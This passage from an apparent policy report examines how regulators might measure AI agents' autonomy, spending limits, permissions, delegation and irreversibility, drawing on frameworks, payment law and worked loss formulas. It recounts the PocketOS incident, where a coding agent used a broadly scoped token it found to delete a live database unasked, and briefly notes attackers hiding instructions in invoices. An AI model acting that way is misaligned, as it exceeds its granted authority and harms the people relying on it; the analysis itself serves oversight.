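In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to grade agents without running them, by reading the orchestration code that connects a model to its tools and controls what happens next. Their scheme has five attributes, each with three grades. Two cover impact (the actions available and the environment they affect), and three cover oversight (how the code arranges the agents' interactions, when it consults a person, and what the user can see).

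Some grades depend on a single setting. In AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents, a developer sets human input to "always", "terminate" or "never". Another setting determines whether the agent's code runs inside a container, which separates it from the rest of the machine.

Three researchers scored ten applications that used AutoGen. Eight received the highest grade for actions, which in this scheme means that they can run arbitrary code. Seven received the highest autonomy grade for human involvement, which means that their agents mostly run without consulting anyone. Cihon and colleagues measured agreement among the researchers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.64 overall and 0.65 for human involvement, but only 0.30 for actions, the lowest of the five categories.

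The attribute closest to granted authority was therefore the hardest to score consistently. Cihon and colleagues say the difficulty arises because developers write custom tools or bring in other frameworks, so AutoGen's settings no longer show everything an agent can do. The figure may also be low partly because kappa tends to be low when nearly all cases fall into one category. It is a rough estimate in any case, since it is based on only ten applications.

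Better agreement would not have distinguished the two agents in the example. Both would receive the middle grade for actions, because a tool that saves a memo and a tool that pays a supplier are both "pre-configured tools". The payment cap might not appear in the code if the company had set it through its bank. Feng and colleagues add that code alone does not capture how an agent and its user interact.

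Cihon and colleagues also raise a problem with scoring human involvement. They ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click. They answer that it might depend on which actions require approval. If so, scoring even the oversight part requires looking at the agent's authority.

Code inspection still takes few resources and avoids the risk of running a dangerous agent, so it is a plausible first screen for large numbers of agents. It also showed that most developers kept AutoGen's default settings for oversight, though one, Composio, consistently turned off the protective container. A regulator might therefore be able to influence many agents through the defaults of a few frameworks.

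### Who takes over when the agent cannot continue

The most detailed scheme comes from finance. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard document for each deployed agent, stating the conditions under which it works reliably. The lead author is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. The September 2026 draft adapts its autonomy tiers from automated driving and defines them by what the agent does and who or what takes over when it can't continue:

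- **T0:** The agent can only read or suggest. A research tool drafts a summary of an earnings call, and an analyst publishes it.
- **T1:** The agent helps with single actions that a person starts, such as drafting one email to a client.
- **T2:** The agent carries out a task with several steps, but a person approves every material action. A loan agent pauses each time before writing to a system.
- **T3:** The agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. A surveillance agent closes low-scoring alerts about trades and escalates unfamiliar patterns.
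- **T4:** Nobody approves actions as they happen. Software blocks anything outside the agent's limits, and if the agent fails, the system has to put itself into a tested safe state. A card-fraud system works this way because it has only milliseconds to decide.

An agent whose limits or fallback nobody has specified gets the status U, for "unprofiled".

Unlike J3016, this scheme classifies agents partly by what people actually do. An agent set up to ask for approval qualifies for T2 only if its logs show that reviewers take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject a proposal. If they approve by reflex, the agent is at T3 regardless of its settings. Hsu and colleagues suggest periodically inserting incorrect proposals to see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands in Claude Code was such a test.

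A higher tier is not necessarily more dangerous. People who monitor a competent system tend to become slow and disengaged, so a T3 agent may depend on a person who isn't ready to take over. Hsu and colleagues conclude that a well-built T4 agent with a tested safe state may be safer than such a T3 agent.

Six modifiers therefore accompany the tier. They record the sensitivity of the data the agent may access, whether its actions are reversible, its effect on customers and markets, whether its set of tools is fixed in advance, who stands behind the whole system, and how many parties it affects. The tier is also only one part of the claim that a Profile makes about a deployment D:

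S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

Here T is the tier and O is the operational design domain, which is the use, data, customers and jurisdiction the agent is intended for. A⁺ and A⁻ are the classes of action the agent may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. The twelve classes of action range from reading data to moving funds, filing reports with regulators, changing access rights and creating further agents.

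A test can show any part of the claim to be false. The claim about actions, for instance, fails if the agent's credentials allow a class of action outside A⁺, so the Profile also covers some of the agent's effective authority. At the lowest level of assurance, an institution compiles the Profile from its own documents and settings. At the next, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at the highest, an independent assessor runs the tests. The Profile would ordinarily become void if the agent were given a new domain or a more consequential class of action, if a critical control were lost, or if a change of model could alter the tested behaviour.

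The Profile comes closer than the other schemes to describing granted authority, but amounts of money play only a small part in it. It puts payments of €20 and €20 million in the same class, "move funds", and lists a payment cap as one of many controls. Hsu and colleagues also decline to reduce a Profile to a single score, and they leave the choice of controls to the institution and its regulators. A regulator that wanted tiers would therefore still have to set the boundaries between them.

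### Agency inside the model

Boddy and Joseph would measure the model itself. For each of their three dimensions of agency (preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence), they propose training probes, simple statistical models that read a property from the numbers passing through the network. One probe would estimate how strongly the property is present. Another would supply a direction, v, in which to change the network's internal state, h:

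h ← h + αv

The number α sets the size of the change. Software would adjust α until the reading matched a target between −1 and 1, making each dimension an "agency slider". An agent in critical infrastructure might have low preference rigidity and low independent operation, but high persistence so that it remains reliable. In addition to legal limits and a ceiling, Boddy and Joseph suggest mandatory testing before release and higher insurance premiums for agents with high agency.

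Boddy and Joseph propose these probes but do not test them. Their proposal builds on work by Chen and colleagues, who used probes to read and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Persistence may be harder to capture because it appears over many steps of a task, and the paper presents no evidence that a single direction in the network corresponds to it. A legal ceiling would also need a unit that means the same thing in different companies' models, which Boddy and Joseph hope to get by calibrating the sliders on a standard set of scenarios.

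Even a perfect slider would not measure authority. If the company set the invoice agent's independence to the minimum, the model might ask more questions during the night, but it would still be allowed to pay out €20,000 without an answer.

### Two agents at the same level

Suppose the memo agent has a standing instruction to write a memo each evening and does so without asking anything. That puts it at level 5 on the scale of Feng and colleagues, whose own example for that level is an agent that researches and writes a report. The invoice agent is also at level 5, because it reads the invoices, decides what to pay and leaves a log for the morning. The two agents have the same level even though a mistake by the invoice agent can cost €20,000, while a mistake by the memo agent produces a memo that somebody throws away.

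The scale can even give the agent with more authority the lower level. Suppose the company now lets the invoice agent pay invoices above €2,000 if the finance manager approves each one. This expands the agent's authority, but it drops to level 4 because it now turns to a user for approval, while the memo agent stays at level 5.

Feng and colleagues call this other dimension agency and treat it as a separate lever for governance, but their five levels don't measure it.

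Some other scales do separate the two agents. Shajari has levels from A0 to A4, and an agent at A1 can analyse and recommend but cannot itself cause a consequential effect. The memo agent would be at A1 and the invoice agent at A3, where agents act alone within set limits. On the scale of Hsu and colleagues, they would probably be at T0 and T4, provided that software enforces the payment caps and the company has tested what happens when the agent fails. Both scales separate the agents because their lowest levels depend on whether an agent can act at all. They are much less useful for comparing agents that can act, since an invoice agent with a daily cap of €2 million would be at the same level as one with a cap of €20,000.

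Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sorts AI agents into four security "scopes", from read-only systems started by a person to fully autonomous systems that start themselves. Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, objects that this single scale conflates whether an agent can change data with whether a person supervises it. A fraud detector that reads millions of transactions a day without supervision but can't block any of them has no obvious place on the scale. An agent that can change records but needs approval each time fits the second scope, but Huang argues that its risks differ in kind from the fraud detector's, and a single scale can't show that difference. Huang also objects to AWS's label for the lowest scope, "No Agency", because a read-only agent can still collect and leak private information.

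Huang's alternative is a grid with three kinds of access (read, write, or both) and three degrees of independence. This handles the fraud detector well. But the memo agent reads files and saves drafts, so it could end up in the same cell as the invoice agent, as an agent that reads and writes unsupervised. A second axis helps only if it measures how much an action matters, and this one doesn't, because "write" covers both saving a draft and making a bank transfer.

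### Guides for designers

Most of the levels' creators did not mean them to rank risk. Feng and colleagues wrote mainly for developers deciding how much to involve users, and they attach practical questions to each level, such as how to keep users at level 4 from approving things without thinking. SAE states that J3016 is not a safety standard, and the 2018 edition describes its levels as "descriptive and informative rather than normative". On this view, the observer level is not flawed for containing both harmless and dangerous agents, because it was not meant to separate them.

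The defence is fair to the scales, but it implies that they are better established as design guides than they are. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that Sheridan later said levels of automation were never intended as "a prescription for designing automation". Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that such frameworks are useful at all for designing highly automated systems. Another criticism, which bears on the liability proposal, is that such levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes". The engineer David Kaber lists this among the objections to them, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

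People also keep using the levels to judge risk, including some of those who designed them. The ARC framework uses Feng and colleagues' levels in classifying agents by risk. Feng and colleagues offer certificates as an aid to risk assessment and suggest more rigorous testing of some components at levels 4 and 5. But they also write that an agent that can earn money entirely by itself poses similar risks to one that can do so after a single click of approval, although the two are at different levels.

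Regulators could still use the levels to decide what sort of oversight an agent needs. At the approver level, they would need evidence that a person actually reviews what they approve. At the observer level, they would need a log that somebody reads and an off-switch that works. They would have to measure separately how much the agent can spend and which accounts it can reach before someone switches it off.

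## Measuring what an agent may spend and reach

Money is the easiest part of an agent's authority to measure, because it comes in units and software can block any payment above a given amount. Still, one number rarely describes what an agent may spend. The invoice agent may spend up to €2,000 per invoice and €20,000 per day, so the company could lose ten times the per-invoice limit in one day.

### Four kinds of cap

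A cap per payment limits the size of a single mistake. But without another limit, the invoice agent could pay a thousand invoices of €2,000 in one night, for a total of €2 million.

A cumulative limit on its own would let one wrong invoice use up the whole €20,000.

A cap on the number of payments would stop an agent from sending hundreds of payments of a few euros each. Such payments might stay below the daily spending limit but take weeks to sort out.

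A cap on total exposure limits how much can be at risk at once, including money the agent has committed but not yet paid. The company could create one by giving the agent a separate account with €30,000 in it and no overdraft. Unlike a daily limit, which resets each day, the account stays empty once the money is spent until somebody refills it.

### The loss before anyone notices

Suppose the invoice agent starts paying fraudulent invoices, and nobody checks its payments against the invoices and bank statements until it has done so for five days. It can pay out €20,000 a day, so the company has €100,000 at risk, fifty times the cap per payment.

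The general formula is:

maximum loss = min(E, k × min(C, n × p))

Here p is the cap per payment, n is the number of payments allowed in each period, and C is the cumulative limit for the period. k is the number of periods before someone notices and stops the agent, and E is the cap on total exposure. "Min" means the smallest of the values in brackets, and a missing limit counts as infinite. The formula assumes that software enforces every limit and that the company recovers nothing.

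The next table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Arrangement | Maximum loss |
|---|---|
| Present limits, accounts reconciled after five days | €100,000 |
| Cap per payment halved to €1,000 | €100,000 |
| At most five payments a day | €50,000 |
| Separate account holding €30,000, refilled only after reconciliation | €30,000 |
| Accounts reconciled every day | €20,000 |

An agent with half the per-payment cap of another can spend just as much in a day if it can make twenty payments instead of ten. A regulator who looked only at the cap would wrongly rank it as having less authority to spend.

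The maximum loss also depends on how the limit defines a day. If the limit resets at midnight, an agent that works overnight can pay €20,000 before midnight and another €20,000 after it. Five nights of work span six calendar days, which raises the maximum loss to €120,000. A limit on any rolling 24-hour period would bring it back to €100,000.

The hardest term to establish is k. The other limits are settings that an inspector can read, while k depends on how quickly people catch errors. Even if a company schedules a reconciliation every five days, a convincing fake invoice may go unnoticed through several of them. A regulator could treat the scheduled interval as the lowest plausible value of k and ask for evidence, such as tests with planted errors, that the checks work.

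Stopping an agent can take time too. Shajari describes a trading order that is approved and then waits in a queue. If new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's limit before the order goes out, a program that treats the order as approved may still send it. Shajari proposes numbering each version of the agent's authority, so that a gateway can reject an order approved under version 41 once version 42 is in force. The method worked in a prototype with a simulated broker, but an outside broker or bank that doesn't check version numbers could still carry out an order that has already left the gateway.

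### Limits for a trading agent

A payment has a fixed size, but a trade leaves the agent holding something whose value keeps changing. Shajari's profile for trading agents therefore has six financial limits, written as a list, or vector:

V = ⟨vₒ, pₘₐₓ, e_g, eₙ, ℓ_d, nₒ⟩

- **vₒ** is the maximum value of one order.
- **pₘₐₓ** is the largest share of the portfolio that one position may take up.
- **e_g** is the maximum gross exposure, which adds up the sizes of all positions.
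- **eₙ** is the maximum net exposure, which subtracts bets on falling prices from bets on rising ones.
- **ℓ_d** is the maximum loss in a day.
- **nₒ** is the maximum number of orders in a set period.

An agent that holds €100,000 of one share and has bet €100,000 against another has a gross exposure of €200,000 and a net exposure of zero. A limit on net exposure alone would allow offsetting bets of any size, even though both could lose money, while a limit on gross exposure alone would treat these positions the same as a €200,000 bet on rising prices. Banks set similar limits for their human traders.

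The limits on order value and order count work like the invoice agent's caps, and multiplying them gives a cumulative limit on trading. The daily loss limit has no counterpart there because it measures a result. Software can check an order's value before sending it, but it can detect a loss only after prices have moved, and a sudden move may push the loss well past the limit before the agent can sell.

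Shajari's sample profile sets four of the six limits: $30,000 per order, 25% of the portfolio per position, gross exposure of 1.0 (presumably the value of the portfolio) and a daily loss of 3%. It also requires a person's approval for orders above $20,000. It omits limits on net exposure and on the number of orders. Without a limit on the number of orders, the agent could buy $30,000 of a share without approval by placing two orders of $15,000, as long as it stayed within the other limits. Anyone measuring authority therefore has to look for missing limits.

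These limits can also change while the agent runs. If the evidence that supports autonomous trading no longer holds, the sample policy cuts the maximum order to $1,000 and requires a person's approval. When the evidence holds again, the limit can rise, up to the ceiling the agent's owner declared. That ceiling is the better figure for a regulatory tier, because the agent can return to it without a new decision by the owner.

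### Amounts in payment law

Payment law already uses amounts to decide how much checking a payment needs. In the European Union, a payer must normally prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). The law calls this strong customer authentication. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets payment providers skip it for small payments:

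| Payment | Cap per payment | Limit on earlier payments since the last authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Remote, such as online | €30 | €100 in total, or five payments |
| Contactless, in a shop | €50 | €150 in total, or five payments |

Both rows combine a cap per payment with either a cumulative limit or a cap on the number of payments. Read literally, the second limit covers only earlier payments, so a payer who has already spent €100 online may spend another €30 before authenticating again. The second limit resets whenever the payer authenticates, whatever the time of day. This ties the financial limit to a human check, so nobody has to estimate k. But a person who authenticates a payment may not have looked at the previous five.

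Most of the invoice agent's payments are far above €30, so the company would have to rely on another exemption. The regulation has several, and some depend on the recipient instead of the amount. A payer can authenticate once to add a supplier to a list of trusted payees, and the provider may then skip the check for payments to that supplier. That exemption sets no cap on the amount. The same applies to a series of payments of the same amount to one payee. Payments that businesses make through dedicated systems can also be exempt if the authorities are satisfied that these systems are at least as secure.

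When authentication is required, the code works only for the amount and payee that the payer approved. A payer can also approve a batch, and the code then covers the total and the named payees. The finance manager could approve a list of invoices this way each evening, and the agent could not redirect the money overnight.

The rules were written mainly to stop someone from impersonating the payer. They are a precedent for grading payments by amount, but the €30 threshold is not evidence of how much an agent can safely spend on someone's behalf.

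India's rules for delegated payments are closer to the case of an agent. They set spending caps according to whether the account holder approves each payment. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs the country's instant payment network, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI). Its UPI Circle feature, announced in NPCI's *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024), lets an account holder delegate payments to up to five others. Under "partial delegation", the delegate starts a payment and the account holder completes it with a PIN, so the ordinary UPI limits apply. Under "full delegation", the delegate can complete the payment alone, but may spend no more than ₹5,000 (about $53) at a time and ₹15,000 (about $158) a month.

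In October 2025 NPCI extended the feature to software and connected devices. According to *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025), a summary by the law firm Khaitan & Co, the caps stayed the same and each new delegate may spend only ₹5,000 in its first 24 hours. Delegates can pay only merchants within India, not other people. Five delegates at ₹15,000 each could still spend ₹75,000 a month from one account, so the cap on a single delegate understates what the account holder has at risk. The account holder also remains liable, according to Bar and Bench's *UPI on Internet of Things*.

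UPI also caps total exposure through a feature called Reserve Pay, which blocks up to ₹10,000 in an account for 90 days to cover several later payments, according to Lawrbit's *What's New in UPI*. Citing a Reuters story, Apetrei's *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (2026) reported that NPCI planned to build on both features with a protocol that would let AI agents make small payments without approval for each one. In early September 2026 the launch seemed about a week away, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026). On 11 September the protocol was on hold while NPCI built safeguards, according to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026). The open issues included who would be liable if an agent went rogue, which the low caps evidently did not settle.

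### Signed mandates

A spending cap is useful to a regulator only if someone can prove what it was when the agent paid. Some payment protocols for agents address this with mandates, which are digital records of what a user asked for and approved. The user's cryptographic signature lets others verify that the record is genuine and unaltered. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses such mandates, according to *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026), an article by a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School.

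Mandates could give an auditor much better evidence than a settings page that anyone can change afterwards. But they would cover only payments made through the protocol. If the agent also had the password to the company's bank account, its mandates would not show that access.

Some products leave the decision to pay with the user. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, requires the user to approve each purchase, much like partial delegation in India. Wagman expects this safeguard to disappear, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is little more than a faster checkout button. If it does, control over spending will depend more on the limits in the user's original instruction.

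### Why counting permissions misleads

Access has no natural unit like the euro. Counting permissions doesn't solve this, because a single permission can be very broad, like the Claude Code rule that allows any Python command, and the kind of permission matters as much as its breadth. Shajari's trading profile lists seven "informational" actions, such as reading the news and recommending a trade, and seven "governance" actions, which include withdrawing cash and changing the risk policy. An agent that may only change the risk policy has fewer permissions than one with all seven informational permissions, but it might be able to raise its own order limit. A regulator could then learn very little from its financial caps. The first thing to establish about an agent's access is therefore whether it can alter its own limits, which Shajari's sample profile forbids.

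The profile also denies any consequential action that isn't on the list of permissions, so the list shows every such action the agent may take. If the software instead allows anything that isn't forbidden, an agent with a short list of permissions can still have very broad access.

Read and write access make different harms possible. An agent that can read the company's supplier records could leak the suppliers' bank details, while one that can edit those records could redirect every later payment, including those that people make. Tomašev and colleagues describe permissions as narrow as reading certain rows of a database or running a single function. In a simple count of permissions, the right to read one row and the right to edit the whole database would each count as one.

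The number of credentials is no better a guide, since one password can open many systems. If the invoice agent logs in with the finance manager's password, it may also be able to reach payroll and tax filings. Tomašev and colleagues warn about the "confused deputy", an agent that an attacker tricks into misusing its valid credentials. The attacker could do this by hiding instructions in an invoice. An inspection should therefore include systems that the agent can reach but has never used.

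*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such broad access is common. The paper explains that developers often give an agent access to everything because it can use only the tools and data it has information about. It is also hard to list the necessary permissions beforehand, because an agent determines what it needs as it works. Asking the user for each permission would interrupt them constantly.

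Wu and colleagues tested whether software could make these decisions instead. They asked 205 people which data they would let an assistant share in various imagined situations, and found that participants often granted too much or too little. They then built a system that predicts a person's choices from their earlier decisions and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time on the predictions it was most confident about. Without any history from the user, accuracy was 66.9%.

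An assistant like this would make an agent's authority harder to measure, because nobody could list the agent's permissions until it had finished working. A regulator could instead measure the most authority the assistant can grant. The study covered only data sharing, and an error rate of about 15% would be much more worrying for payments.

### Harmless permissions that are harmful together

Suppose the invoice agent may pay only suppliers on an approved list, and may also correct mistakes in supplier records, including bank account numbers. Each permission seems reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent replace a supplier's account number with any other and send payments there, so the approved list no longer limits where the money goes.

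European payment law can allow a payment to a trusted payee without authentication, but it always requires authentication to change the list of trusted payees. The company could similarly let the agent pay suppliers while requiring a person to approve every change to the suppliers' details.

Nobody can examine every combination this way. An agent with 20 permissions has 190 possible pairs and more than a million combinations of all sizes. A practical inspection would look for a few known dangerous pairs, such as reading private data combined with sending messages outside the company, or creating new accounts combined with granting them rights. It would miss combinations that nobody had thought of.

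The problem gets worse when different agents hold different permissions. One might edit the supplier records and another make the payments, so neither would look dangerous if inspected alone. Tomašev and colleagues point out that someone can deliberately split a harmful goal into tasks that each look innocent. Shajari leaves to future work the harm that permitted actions can cause when combined across agents.

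Access is therefore better recorded as a profile than as a count. The profile would list the systems each credential opens, the operations it allows there, how many records it covers and where the agent can send information. Shajari treats one grant as contained in another if it is no more permissive in any respect, so the invoice agent has less authority without the right to edit supplier records. But this test can't rank an agent that reads payroll data against one that edits the supplier list, because each can do something the other can't.

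### Agents that delegate to other agents

An agent can also pass on part of its authority. The invoice agent might use one sub-agent to read invoices and another to send payments. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a sub-agent receive only the part of its parent's permissions that it needs for its task. The invoice reader would then have no access to the payment service, so a malicious invoice that took control of it could not make it send money. They also propose that access to sensitive systems end when the task does.

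They also suggest separate permissions for delegation. An agent may be good at paying invoices but bad at judging whether another agent is trustworthy, so it might need an outside verifier to approve the delegation. Shajari's stricter sample profile allows delegation only to agents that execute orders, and those agents can't delegate further.

The rule that a sub-agent should hold no more authority than its parent does not limit total spending. Suppose the invoice agent creates three sub-agents and gives each a copy of its own limits. Each sub-agent complies with the rule, but together the four agents can pay out €80,000 a day, or €400,000 in five days. Copying a permission to read a file, by contrast, does not give the agents access to any more files, although each copy adds another place from which the contents could leak.

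The budgets therefore have to add up:

s + b₁ + b₂ + … + bₘ ≤ B

B is the parent's cumulative limit, s is the amount it keeps to spend itself, and b₁ to bₘ are the budgets of its m sub-agents. The company could also have them all draw on one shared total, which would be simpler to audit. Either way, a regulator should measure the authority of the whole group, since a deployer could otherwise move into a lower tier by dividing one agent into ten.

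Withdrawing a permission has to work for the whole group too. If the company blocks the invoice agent but not its sub-agents, payments continue and k keeps rising. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic "circuit breakers" that cancel active credentials throughout the chain when an agent behaves suspiciously.

Long chains may also cross company boundaries. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, notes that an agent may depend on another firm's model, data provider or wallet operator, each of which has its own suppliers. The original user can hardly inspect them all. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authority. Since an agent has no assets of its own, a company would have to cover any liability the agent accepted. These design proposals have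 yet to be tested in a working market of agents.

### Authority to spend and authority to judge

Wagman writes that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge" and objects that measuring spending leaves out what matters most to the user. For example, an agent asked to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000 might book nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accept an offer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The agent would have stayed within its budget and every merchant would have delivered what it ordered, but the family couldn't use the holiday.

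The invoice agent could fail in the same way by paying €1,900 to an approved supplier for goods that never arrived, without breaking any of its limits. Shajari observes that organisations have long relied on employees to hold back in such cases, even when the rules allow them to proceed. An employee may sense that something is wrong and may also fear losing their job, whereas an agent has no job to lose and can't be relied on to sense the problem.

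More specific limits can replace some of this judgement. Wagman proposes that mandates record the user's priorities and when the agent must ask first, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". Software can check whether a ticket is refundable, just as it can refuse to pay an invoice that doesn't match a purchase order and a delivery note. Each rule leaves the agent fewer choices. This suggests also measuring how much the agent may decide within its budget. An agent that may spend $5,000 on one named flight has much less authority than one that may spend $5,000 on any holiday it chooses.

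Other parts of judgement are harder to turn into rules. A mandate can set a maximum distance from the beach, but it can't list everything that would ruin a holiday. A signature also can't prove that the agent understood the user or acted in their interest. Wagman worries about platforms that earn money from merchants, since an agent could favour a merchant that pays for placement while respecting every limit in its mandate. She proposes a duty of loyalty for agents and rules that set in advance who bears the loss.

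The objection is therefore a good argument for duties beyond spending limits, but tiers can still be based on those limits. Although the $5,000 cap can't make the agent choose the right weekend, it shows how much the family could lose if the agent chooses badly. A regulator could use that amount to decide which agents need their judgement tested.

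## Measuring irreversibility and time without supervision

The formula for the invoice agent's maximum loss assumes the company recovers nothing. A regular supplier that is paid twice will probably return the extra payment, but a fraudster will not. Two companies with the same spending limits can therefore face quite different losses, depending on which payments they can reverse and how soon someone checks them.

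### Undoing a state and undoing a consequence

How hard an action is to undo depends on the kind of effect it has. An action can change state, meaning the contents of a file, database or account. It can also have consequences, meaning what people and other systems do because of that change.

A technician can restore a deleted file from a backup exactly as it was. Recalling an email may remove it from the recipient's mailbox, but a recipient who has read it still knows what it said. One action can have both reversible and irreversible effects. If the invoice agent overwrites a supplier's account number, a clerk can put the old number back in a minute, but that doesn't return payments already sent to the wrong account.

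Consequences also tend to grow over time. The old account number is as easy to restore on Friday as on Monday, but by Friday more money has gone to the wrong account.

### Ways to grade it

The simplest measure of irreversibility is a yes-or-no test. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its models, applied one to nearly a million actions and counted sending an email to a customer as irreversible. Such a test is practical at that scale, but it puts a polite reply to a customer in the same class as publishing that customer's medical history. It also cannot properly classify a payment that the recipient might or might not return.

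An ordinal grade ranks actions. When Anthropic examined flagged sessions of Claude Code, it had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file was a 0, deleting rows from a live company database was a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code was a 10. These grades can separate the polite reply from the disclosure, but the distances between them have no fixed meaning, so an 8 isn't twice as bad as a 4. The scale also mixes irreversibility with the size of the harm, so a regulator who saw only the 7 wouldn't know whether the company had a backup of the deleted rows.

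A deployer can measure recovery by the hours until the service works again, the money spent on repairs, and the share of the lost data or money that comes back. It can then compare these with what it could bear. But someone has to estimate them before anything goes wrong, which is difficult. Recovering €1,900 might take a phone call if it went to a regular supplier, but might take months and fail if it went to a fraudster. For a database, the deployer can at least rehearse recovery by restoring a copy and timing it.

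### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The most detailed account of the deletion and recovery comes from Railway, the company that hosted the database. Railway has an interest in how the incident is portrayed, but it admits several faults of its own.

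In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and decided that deletion was a reasonable step. It found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send one command to Railway's API, the interface other software uses to give Railway instructions. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, far more than the work required.

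A person deleting the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but the API deleted it immediately, "with no way to undo it". The command also made the customer's backups appear to be gone. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, began reconstructing what he could from payment records, calendars and emails.

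Then Railway recovered the database. It keeps offsite copies in case of hardware failure or a natural disaster, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Yet when another customer lost data through the same command on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the deletion was permanent. A yes-or-no test based on the provider's advice would have wrongly classified the PocketOS deletion as irreversible.

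Calling the incident "reversible" would also have been misleading. The data was recovered, but PocketOS had a 30-hour outage, and its customers could not regain that time. Recovery time captures this loss. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, lists both the outage and "significant data loss", so an inspector relying on it would have overestimated the data loss.

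Whether a deletion can be undone therefore depends on the route the agent can use and where the backups are. A backup that the agent can delete with the same command offers little protection, and a deployer shouldn't count on copies it doesn't know about or has no right to demand. Reversibility can also change without any action by the deployer. Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay, which made that permission less dangerous for every agent that held it.

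A delay before an action becomes permanent helps only if somebody notices the action before the delay ends. If an agent deletes a database on Friday evening and nobody checks until Monday morning, a delay that ends over the weekend will not save the data.

### Harm per session

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, put irreversibility and time without supervision into one calculation. They work at the US Federal Reserve, though the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They start from the way banks estimate the expected loss on a loan, which is the probability of default, times the share of the debt lost in a default, times the amount owed. For an agent they propose:

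expected harm ≈ PHA × SGH × BR

PHA is the probability of a harmful action, SGH is the severity given harm, and BR is the "blast radius", meaning the records, accounts, systems or money within the action's reach. The first two have formulas of their own:

PHA = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

SGH = magnitude × (1 − ψ)

ψ = P(detected in time) × P(repaired, if detected)

Here h is the chance that any one consequential action is harmful, T is the number of such actions between human checks, and ψ (psi) is recoverability.

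Suppose the company has a 50% chance of spotting a wrong payment before the recipient moves the money, and an 80% chance of getting it back if it does. Recoverability is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the company can expect to lose 60% of the payment. If more frequent reconciliation raised the chance of spotting it to 90%, recoverability would be 0.72 and the expected loss would fall to 28%, with the same agent, permissions and bank. Time without supervision affects the result in two ways, through the number of actions and through the chance of catching a mistake while it can still be repaired.

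Nagaraj and Lee propose that each institution keep a register of its agents' autonomy (measured as T), reversibility and blast radius, and use it to sort the agents into tiers. In an illustration close to the running example, they put an agent that makes irreversible external payments with little review in a different tier from one that drafts internal memos, even if both use the same model.

### How errors accumulate

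If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of being a harmful error, the chance of at least one harmful error in 100 actions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

| Unchecked actions | Chance of at least one harmful error | Average number of harmful errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.1% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1 |

Doubling the number of actions slightly less than doubles the chance of an error. Nagaraj and Lee state that the chance rises more than proportionally, but the figures above come from their own formula.

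The formula is a better guide than elapsed time because it counts actions. The invoice agent might make ten payments in a night, while a coding agent can make hundreds of changes in an hour, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. A register should therefore record both the hours and the number of consequential actions between checks.

Checking the agent's work more often shortens the time that an error goes unnoticed, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of errors. If the company inspects the work after every 100 payments instead of every 1,000, the chance of at least one harmful error in 1,000 payments is still 63%. A check lowers the number of errors only if it happens before the payment leaves or leads somebody to fix the cause.

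The assumption of independence is doubtful, partly because an agent that has misunderstood something may repeat the mistake. Suppose an agent handles invoices in batches of 100, and in one of every 1,000 batches it misreads the currency and gets every payment wrong. Over 1,000 payments the average number of errors is still one, but the chance of any error is only about 1%, and when it happens there are 100 of them. A model that assumes independence would greatly overstate the chance of any error and understate how many errors occur when there are any.

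The danger of an action also depends partly on what came before it. Abdelwahab observes that an agent that makes a mistake tends to carry on and may do more damage while trying to repair it. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of security research on agents, that a seemingly harmless step, such as listing the files in a folder, can prepare for a destructive one.

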